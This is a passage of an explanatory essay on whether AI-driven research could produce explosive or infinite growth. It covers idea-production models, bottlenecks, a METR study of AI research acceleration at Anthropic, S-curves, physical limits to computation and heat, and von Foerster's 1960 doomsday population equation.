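| 0.5 | grows with *A* | 1.25 | 16% shorter | 3,100 | infinite after 11.5 years |
| 1 | fixed | 0 | twice as long | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 1 | grows with *A* | 0.75 | 19% longer | 12 | 56 |

Handing the research to AI speeds up progress whether β is 0.5 or 1, but when β is 1 the growth rate still declines, only more slowly. The first doubling takes 1.8 years if β is 0.5 and 2.2 years if β is 1, so it would not show which value was correct.

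This model strengthens the feedback by assuming that AI does every part of the job and that improvements take effect at once, without the delays that Ord describes. But it leaves out growth in the number and speed of computers, which would add to research effort.

### How quickly returns diminish

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the research effort behind it, which they measured as research spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. This ratio fell in most of the cases they studied. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since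 the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster.

The figure for chips favours an explosion, though it sounds like a strong argument against one. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If λ is 1, this gives a β of about 0.2, far below the threshold. The estimate of β for the whole economy is about 3, so each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times the effort of the one before.

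These numbers differ so much partly because different things are being doubled. The feedback depends on doubling whatever supplies the AI researchers. Twice as many transistors can run roughly twice as many AI researchers, while doubling national productivity has no such direct effect. But the research spending behind the 18-fold figure also pays for equipment and trial production, which extra AI labour could not replace, so we can't conclude from the low β for chips that AI alone could improve chips at an accelerating rate.

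Software fits the model best, because a better algorithm runs on existing machines. Studies of software usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is enough to test the threshold because growth diverges when the ratio is above 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, slightly too low for an explosion. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were higher, but too uncertain to rule out either outcome. The computing power available for experiments also grew along with the number of researchers. An estimate that leaves it out will attribute its contribution to the researchers, so the true returns to labour alone could be lower.

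### Growth rates that rise for ever, and infinite output

An explosion in software would not necessarily make the whole economy explode. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of economic explosion. In a *Type I* explosion, growth is super-exponential but finite at every date, while in a *Type II* explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II, though Vinge was mainly concerned with the limits of prediction.

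Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines make all the goods, including more machines, while technology improves at a steady rate from outside the loop. Output is then *A* times *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output, and machines wear out at a rate *d*, the growth rate of output is

g + sA − d

where *g* is the growth rate of technology. Say that each machine initially produces a third of its own value in a year, and that the economy reinvests 20 per cent of output. If technology grows by 2 per cent a year and 5 per cent of the machines wear out, output grows by 3.7 per cent a year at first. After 35 years, *A* has doubled and output grows by 10 per cent a year. After 70 years, it grows by 24 per cent.

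Type II can follow if machines also do all the research. With λ equal to 1, the number of research machines replaces *L* in the idea production function, and people still make the goods. The growth rate of technology is then KA^(−β). The growth rate of the stock of machines, ignoring wear, is proportional to A/K, because better technology means more output to reinvest. *K* cancels when these two growth rates are multiplied, so their product is proportional to A^(1−β). Aghion and colleagues show that technology eventually grows faster than the machines do, so its growth rate exceeds the square root of this product. When β is below 1, the square root is a positive power of *A*, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Growing numbers of ordinary machines are enough for the proof, provided that they can do everything a researcher does, and it doesn't require a single brilliant machine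 that redesigns itself.

### Inputs that AI cannot multiply

Most economists challenge the argument on that proviso. A *bottleneck* is an input that is needed for output, is hard to replace and grows slowly. AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, so a million extra researchers would be of limited use if they all had to queue for the same computers.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input puts a ceiling on output, however plentiful the other becomes. Take two equally weighted inputs, research labour *L* and experimental computing power *C*, with an elasticity of 0.5. Research output is then

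R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

With L = C = 1, output is 1. If AI raises L to 10 and C stays at 1, output is 1.8, and raising L to 100 brings it to 1.98. As L goes to infinity, 1/L goes to zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited AI labour only doubles the pace of research.

This result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
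|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | unlimited |

A company that had just gained ten times as much research labour could hardly tell which of the last three rows applied by measuring its output, even though the rows imply completely different limits. A limit also rises if the scarce input grows. If computing power for experiments doubled every year, research output could too, so this kind of bottleneck restricts how fast output grows but doesn't necessarily stop it from growing.

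In one respect, scarce people limit research less than scarce computers do, because people can move to other tasks. The main model of Aghion and colleagues divides research into many tasks, all necessary, and assigns each one to either people or machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines do 90 per cent of the tasks in unlimited quantity, the same researchers can all work on the remaining 10 per cent, giving each of these tasks ten times as many people. The automated tasks also no longer limit output, which contributes another factor of ten. Research output can therefore rise to a ceiling of 100 times its original level. With 99 per cent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10,000 times the original level.

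If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, technology grows exponentially. In this example, automating 2 per cent of these tasks a year makes effective research effort grow by 4 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, technology then grows by 8 per cent a year, even though the number of human researchers never changes. An explosion requires machines to take over every task.

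With an elasticity of exactly 1, however, Aghion and colleagues find that partial automation can be enough to make output infinite in finite time. In one of their cases, where machines do half the tasks in both production and research and β is 0.5, this happens if output rises faster than the square root of technology. Jones later noted in the margin of the chapter that the last step of the published proof is wrong, and credited Phil Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. With an elasticity above 1, reinvestment leads to infinite output under fairly general conditions, even without automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to think that the elasticity is below 1. That is a sensible judgement about the past, when people were necessary almost everywhere, but AI that can do a researcher's whole job would change which tasks need people.

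They also discuss bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, while power plants made only modest gains. Economic growth did not accelerate, which they treat as a warning that the tasks hardest to improve determine overall growth. They connect this with Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, improved enormously and now makes up a small part of output, so further improvements add little. William Nordhaus has looked in economic statistics for signs that computers are escaping this pattern.

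They also object that if each invention becomes obsolete as soon as the next arrives, the profit from inventing falls towards zero, and companies stop paying for whatever part of research still needs people. This would slow private research, but governments could pay for the human part, and the objection wouldn't apply if machines did all the research.

### Several feedback loops at once

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) reply to the bottleneck objection with a model that has several feedback channels. AI can speed up research on chips as well as software, and a larger economy can pay for more computers and research. One of their simulations reaches a singularity within six years.

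Two technologies can diverge when they improve together, even if growth in each would slow down alone. For example, let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *H* the performance of chips, so that the amount of AI research labour is proportional to *S* times *H*. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75 in each field. If only software improves, the exponent is 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, and growth slows down. The same is true if only chips improve. But if both improve together from the same starting point, labour grows as the square of either one. The exponent becomes 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 1.25, and both quantities diverge. An estimate of returns in software alone could miss this effect.

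However, a combined loop can run only as fast as its parts allow, and the economy has to produce and sell goods before it can reinvest the proceeds. The simulation's six-year result depends on its assumptions about returns, automation and investment. By Ord's theorem, reaching infinity at the end of those six years would require generation times that shrink towards zero. More channels also help only with inputs that at least one of them can expand. Computing power is a temporary bottleneck if AI research can pay for more computers, but faster chips do not remove the delay if every new drug still requires a five-year trial in people.

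### What an outside team measured at Anthropic

Until recently, these arguments had to rely on data about chips, chess and national economies. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use.

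METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's equivalent statement that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

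The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

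METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

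If overall progress doubles in speed, research labour must have increased by more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tries to estimate how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI capability improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If both contributed equally before, and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for AI being only part of the cause. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and have an elasticity of 1. Output then rises with the square root of labour, so she squares the range and gets a four- to ninefold increase in labour.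 She raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

In the bottleneck example, by contrast, the elasticity is 0.5 and no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, which fits badly with most of Cotra's range. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, by the same calculation. A four- to ninefold increase in labour would achieve that even with the tight bottleneck. Whether the data conflict with a bottleneck therefore depends on which of METR's estimates is correct, and the public evidence does not settle that.

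Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In her model, however, ideas become harder to find, so AI must keep multiplying researchers' labour just to hold progress at its new speed. A doubled pace that lasts for a year could be a step up to a faster exponential or the early part of a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and one comparison between two periods is not enough to tell which. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

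Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of research that AI leads is closer to the quantity used in the models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own AI models, and people still supervised the work Claude led, so it was not fully automated. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

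Even if the 26 per cent were fully automated, research output could rise by a factor of only 1.8 in the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, far below the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra infers. The gap may arise because AI contributes a great deal to work that people still lead, or because research tasks can replace one another more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Raising the automated share from 26 to 90 per cent would lift the model's limit from 1.8 to 100, so most of the possible acceleration depends on automating tasks that people still lead.

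## What slows growth down: saturation and physical limits

Research that speeds itself up still has to draw on something, whether electricity, raw materials or ideas that nobody has had yet. The simplest model of growth on a limited supply is the *logistic curve* or *S-curve*, which starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Pierre Verhulst first published it in 1838, as a model of population growth, and biologists still apply it to colonies of yeast, as in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014). Its equation is

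dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where *K* is the ceiling. The growth rate is k(1 − A/K). It is almost exactly *k* while *A* is tiny, half of *k* at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling itself. The rate of change is greatest at the halfway point, called the midpoint or inflection point.

### Why the early part looks exponential

Let *E* be the size that *A* would have if it had grown exponentially at the rate *k* from the same starting size A0. The solution of the logistic equation is A = E/(1 + (E − A0)/K), and when A0 is very small compared with the ceiling, this is approximately

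A = E/(1 + E/K)

For a quantity that initially doubles every two years, the two curves compare as follows:

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic is lower by | Exponential reaches the ceiling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20 years |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 13 years |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% | 7 years |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 2 years |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | – |

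If measurements are accurate to 5 per cent, the gap can't be detected until the exponential reaches about a twentieth of the ceiling, less than nine years before it would reach the ceiling itself. In practice the gap is even harder to detect, because forecasters have to estimate *k* from the same data, and a small shortfall looks like a slightly lower growth rate.

### Estimating a ceiling from early data

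The ceiling enters the equation only through the factor 1 − A/K, which is close to 1 for small *A*, whatever *K* is. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) concludes that early data are good for estimating the growth rate and nearly useless for estimating the ceiling, and that the reverse is true of late data. The logistic curve is one of the easier cases for estimating the ceiling, because its growth rate starts to fall immediately, if only slightly. If growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that, even unlimited, error-free data from before the slowdown fit any higher ceiling equally well. Kurzweil's lily pads would grow this way if nothing held them back until they were close to the shore.

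Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, used simulation to test how well a curve's ceiling can be estimated from partial data. He took 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors, and fitted the curve with a standard program. The program found no answer with points from the first 12 per cent of the climb, and it also failed with points up to the midpoint. When the data extended to 88 per cent of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and at 95 per cent from 0.90 to 1.18. The test was harsh, because the typical random error was about seven times the height of the curve at its left-hand end.

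Theodore Modis, who estimates he has fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves to historical data, is more optimistic. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), he reports that data covering half the curve, with errors of about 10 per cent, determine the ceiling to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the true curve is logistic. He also warns that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. He tried to correct for this when forecasting the number of American Nobel laureates, but ten years later his forecast was still 18 per cent too low.

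A forecaster also has to decide which quantity has the ceiling. Modis found that fitting Microsoft's revenue and fitting its cumulative revenue gave dramatically different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative fit because he thought the company's niche might be about half full. Cumulative revenue on a logistic curve grows fastest at the halfway point, so annual revenue should have been near its peak in 2007. It has since grown more than fivefold, before adjusting for inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft became "a different species", and its move into cloud computing might qualify, but such an exception could excuse almost any failed forecast of a ceiling.

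Forecasts that growth is about to level off have a poor record. Sandberg and colleagues find that they typically place the midpoint of the growth curve close to the present. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the US and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Others have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, but world production has kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper forecast that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by the following year the count was at least ten times higher.

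When a technology's growth slows, it may be nearing a ceiling, or it may be settling into a slower exponential. Epidemic curves can be ambiguous in the same way. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model with lockdowns to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. The model gave only a 26 per cent chance that the existing measures would bring cases to a peak. Otherwise, cases would keep growing exponentially at a slower rate until the virus ran short of people to infect. Cases did peak around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown. The uncertainty remained when the researchers repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data.

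### A new S-curve for every old one

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off. In his view, when one approach, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limits, another replaces it and overall growth remains exponential. Sandberg cites Meyer and Vallee, who similarly argued that growth in power, speed and typesetting had been faster than exponential and was made up of smaller logistic curves. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* finds the same pattern in several schools of innovation research that use different methods, but warns that research in this field is notoriously poor.

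For the total to stay exponential, the succession has to meet definite conditions. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling *m* times as high as the last and follows it after *T* years, with a curve of the same shape. Moving forward by *T* years then replaces every curve by one *m* times as high, so

A(t + T) = mA(t)

The total may rise in waves, but on average it grows exponentially. If the ceiling rises 32-fold every ten years, the total doubles every two years. If each technology instead adds the same amount as the last, the total grows only linearly. If the ceilings still rise 32-fold but each interval is 20 per cent longer than the one before, the total eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. If each interval is 20 per cent shorter, infinitely many intervals fit into 50 years, and the total becomes infinite in that time, provided that each technology also grows correspondingly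 faster.

Each new technology must also start out growing faster than the total, because it has to go from a negligible share of the total to nearly all of it. It must exist well before anyone needs it. Modis calculates that the handover is smoothest when the new curve is 3 per cent complete and the old one about 90 per cent. If a successor in the 32-fold series arrives ten years late, its ceiling must be 1,024 times its predecessor's to return the total to its trend.

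In a model of city growth that Sandberg reviews, innovations must come ever faster. Larger cities produce more per inhabitant, so growth between innovations is faster than exponential, and a city collapses unless each innovation arrives in time. The interval between innovations is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where *X* is the city's size at the start of the interval and β measures how strongly output rises with size. If β is 1.2, the interval halves each time the city grows 32-fold. To avoid collapse indefinitely, people would have to produce infinitely many innovations before a fixed date.

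These models don't explain where the next technology comes from. Demand helps, because a company whose product is reaching its limit has a reason to fund the search for a replacement, but there may not be one to find. The examples are also a biased sample, since long exponential trends exist only where new technologies kept replacing old ones. Airliner cruising speeds, by contrast, have hardly changed since the 1960s, apart from Concorde, which had no successor. A past succession is some evidence that a field has more than one workable approach, but it doesn't show how many remain, and all of them have to obey the same physics.

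### Limits on expansion, information and computing

Nothing can travel faster than light, so after *t* years a civilisation can occupy a volume of at most (4/3)πc³t³, where *c* is the speed of light. This maximum volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a millennium. Growth that needs matter and energy from space must eventually slow to this rate.

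Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when the speed of light would limit growth in energy use if people used all the energy of every star they reached. To keep energy use growing at an annual rate *r*, the frontier has to move outwards each year by *r*/3 times its distance from the centre, so it would need to move at the speed of light once it was 3/*r* light years out. Growth of 1 per cent a year would reach this limit 300 light years out, about 4,400 years from now, and growth of 15 per cent would reach it 20 light years out, after about 240 years.

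The *Bekenstein bound* limits the information in an object of radius *R* and total energy *E* (including the energy equivalent of its mass) to

2πRE/(ħc log 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived it from the theory of black holes. If an object could hold more information than this, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. For 1 kilogram and a radius of 1 metre, the bound is about 10^43 bits.

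In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that a laptop with a mass of 1 kilogram and a volume of 1 litre could store at most about 2 × 10^31 bits. Reaching that limit would require converting its matter into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Storing one bit per atom, which Lloyd considers much more achievable, would give about 10^25 bits.

Energy also limits speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2E) of time to change into a state distinguishable from its current one, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. For 1 kilogram, the limit is 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the computer into parallel parts doesn't raise the limit, because each part has less energy and is proportionally slower. Lloyd calculates that correcting errors at full speed would give off about 4 × 10^26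 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, even with one error in ten billion operations. For ordinary matter, he puts the limit at about 10^40 operations per second.

Heat also limits computation. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, but the laws of physics never merge two states of a whole system, so the lost information must go into the surroundings. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing a bit releases at least k_B × T × log 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for current chips.

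The table compares these limits with a laptop that stores one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) and a processor that draws one kilowatt at today's efficiency.

| Quantity | Now | Limit | Doublings left | Time, at two years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, with erasure | 10^13 | 3 × 10^19 | 22 | 43 years |
| Bits stored, one per atom in 1 kg | 8 × 10^12 | 10^25 | 40 | 80 years |
| Bits stored, 1 kg in 1 litre | 8 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^31 | 61 | 122 years |
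| Bits stored, Bekenstein bound for 1 kg and 1 m | 8 × 10^12 | 10^43 | 100 | 200 years |
| Operations per second, 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10^16 | 10^40 | 80 | 159 years |
| Operations per second, 1 kg at most | 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 | 115 | 231 years |

The highest storage bound is 10^18 times the lowest, but at this pace storage would grow from one to the other in only 120 years. Lloyd made a similar calculation around 2000, when computers performed about 10^10 operations per second. He found that they would reach his limit in 250 years if Moore's law continued to hold, which he thought highly unlikely.

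Landauer's principle sets the tightest limit in the table, and it is the only limit there with a known way around it. It applies only to steps that lose information, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose none. Real machines would still have to erase their errors, so some heat is unavoidable. Markov (2014) writes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that engineers have circumvented some supposed limits before, but that their difficulties with emerging technologies may point to limits that are still unknown. Particular designs reach their limits much sooner. Forethought cites an estimate that the present type of chip can become only about 200 times more efficient, which is fewer than eight doublings.

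### Heat from growing energy use

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. This heat currently averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). The greenhouse gases that people have added contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat hardly matters yet. But waste heat rises in proportion to energy use, and even clean energy from nuclear fusion would produce it.

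The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If human activity adds *Q* watts per square metre, balance returns when the temperature has risen by the fraction

(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1

Warming of 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for people. It would require a *Q* of about 42, roughly a thousand times today's figure, which is only ten doublings away. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calculate that energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would reach this point by 2370. They stress that slower growth would postpone the date but not change the limit.

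| Threshold | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Time at 2% a year | Time at two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 12 °C | 1,000 | 10 | 350 years | 20 years |
| Warming of 42 °C, with the oceans at risk | 4,300 | 12 | 420 years | 24 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 13 | 460 years | 26 years |
| The whole output of the Sun | 2 × 10^13 | 44 | 1,540 years | 88 years |

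Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes only from sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, using solar power reduces the warming from a given amount of energy by at most a factor of about three, and covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C.

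More fuel would not extend growth for long either. The deuterium in the oceans could supply fusion power at today's rate of energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, the deuterium would last only about 1,900 years by Nachtrieb and Smith's equations, and the heat would become unbearable long before then. They also calculate that at 15 per cent growth, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. That date is too early, because the calculation applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which by their estimate accounts for 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, to all energy use from the start.

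### Finite but possibly distant

All these limits rule out infinite growth, but few would restrict growth in the next few decades. Sandberg says the limits on information at most preclude infinite storage. The Bekenstein bound would still leave room for a hundred doublings. The heat limit is much closer, and energy use on Earth would reach it after about two decades of doubling every two years. People could move industry into space or get more from each joule. Computing could double 22 times through more efficient chips before it needed more energy.

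Forethought, in a note it calls rough, estimates that AI could progress by a total factor of about 10^23, made up of 10^12 from better software, 10^6 from better chip technology and 10^5 from making more chips with solar power collected on Earth. The software figure is the least certain. Forethought starts from estimates that a person learns from about 10^24 operations in a lifetime and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of 10^5 if operations in human learning and AI training are equally useful. It then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10, because a better learner than the human brain seems possible.

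The figure for chip production assumes capturing about 3,000 times as much energy as we do today. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that this would warm the Earth by about 10 °C even with ideal solar panels, so people would probably want to stop before reaching this limit. Forethought adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

How soon growth reaches a ceiling depends on its rate and on whether that rate increases. The factor of 10^12 for software is about 40 doublings, which would take 80 years at two years each, or ten years at three months each. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the 40th and 100th doublings would finish about a tenth of a millisecond apart. The minimum length of a research cycle would prevent growth from getting that fast. But if doublings kept getting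 shorter in this way, even a huge error in the estimated ceiling would barely change the date of the explosion, though it would greatly change its size.

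## What the long record of population and output shows

The date given by one forecast of infinite growth has already come. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates, and the curve became infinite on the date in the title. A month before that date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

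### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate, such as fruit flies in a bottle, because each one competes with the others for food. But people can form coalitions. In the terms of game theory, a population that cooperates fully is a single player whose only opponent is nature, and a larger coalition may be a stronger player. The growth rate could then rise with the number of people, *N*:

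growth rate of N = aN^(1/k)

Multiplying by *N* gives the power-law equation with an exponent of 1 + 1/k. The exponent is above 1 for every positive *k*, so the population becomes infinite at a finite date no matter how weakly cooperation helps. The data could affect only the date and how steeply the population climbs.

They estimated the constants from 24 population figures, ranging from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

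N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The power is so close to 1 that growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points out that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

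Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the doomsday date was robust. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his time to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun and found that the first human would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

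The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner later proposed a simpler version, 200 billion divided by (2025 − year). For 1960, this is 200 billion divided by 65, or 3.1 billion. The table compares both formulas with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Simple formula | 1960 formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
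| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 13 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 40 | 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades after publication, there were more people than the 1960 formula predicted. *Papers on World Population*, on Umpleby's website, lists follow-up articles in *Science*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

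The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. According to *World population*, an encyclopedia article, growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year between 1965 and 1970 and had fallen to 1.1 per cent by 2015–2020. The formula's rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was about 1.7 per cent in the late 1960s and rose from then on. Actual growth dropped below that rate in the 1970s, but the population was then above the curve, so the curve took about twenty years to catch up. During those years, the totals in the table would have seemed to confirm the formula even though growth no longer followed it.

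### Why population growth slowed

On the 1960 curve, each doubling takes about half of the time left until doomsday. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, and calculates that the formula implied five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Biology would have prevented such fast doubling, because children take at least fifteen years or so to grow up and have children of their own. Kenya's population grew by nearly 4 per cent a year around 1980, and hardly any country has sustained more than that without immigration. On von Hoerner's formula, the world would have reached that rate in 2000, with 8 billion people.

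But world population growth never got near this limit. It peaked at about 2 per cent a year, then slowed because people began to have fewer children. As countries grow richer and healthier, death rates usually fall first, which speeds up population growth, and birth rates fall some decades later. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

Cohen's claim that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families is true of the equation but not of the article. The article called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, and calculated that this would require halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, mostly without the taxes on large families that the article mentioned. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said in 1960 that von Foerster did not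 really expect an infinite population. Rocha, who discussed the article with him, says the same in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha takes von Foerster's larger point to be that past data cannot predict systems that adapt. This may be reading later views into the article, which also said that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years.

### A second look at the population curve

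The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with modern data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plotted 1/*N* instead of *N*. On such a plot, a hyperbola is a straight line that falls to zero at the date of the singularity, so departures from it are easy to see.

He found four stages rather than one curve. From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, the population grew exponentially and doubled roughly every 1,900 years. Growth then became gradually faster than exponential, following the equation

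dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

in which the first term dominates while *N* is small and the second when *N* is large. Around 1700, the rate of change quadrupled, and until 2000 the population followed a hyperbola that would have become infinite in 2030. Since 2000, it has fallen below that hyperbola.

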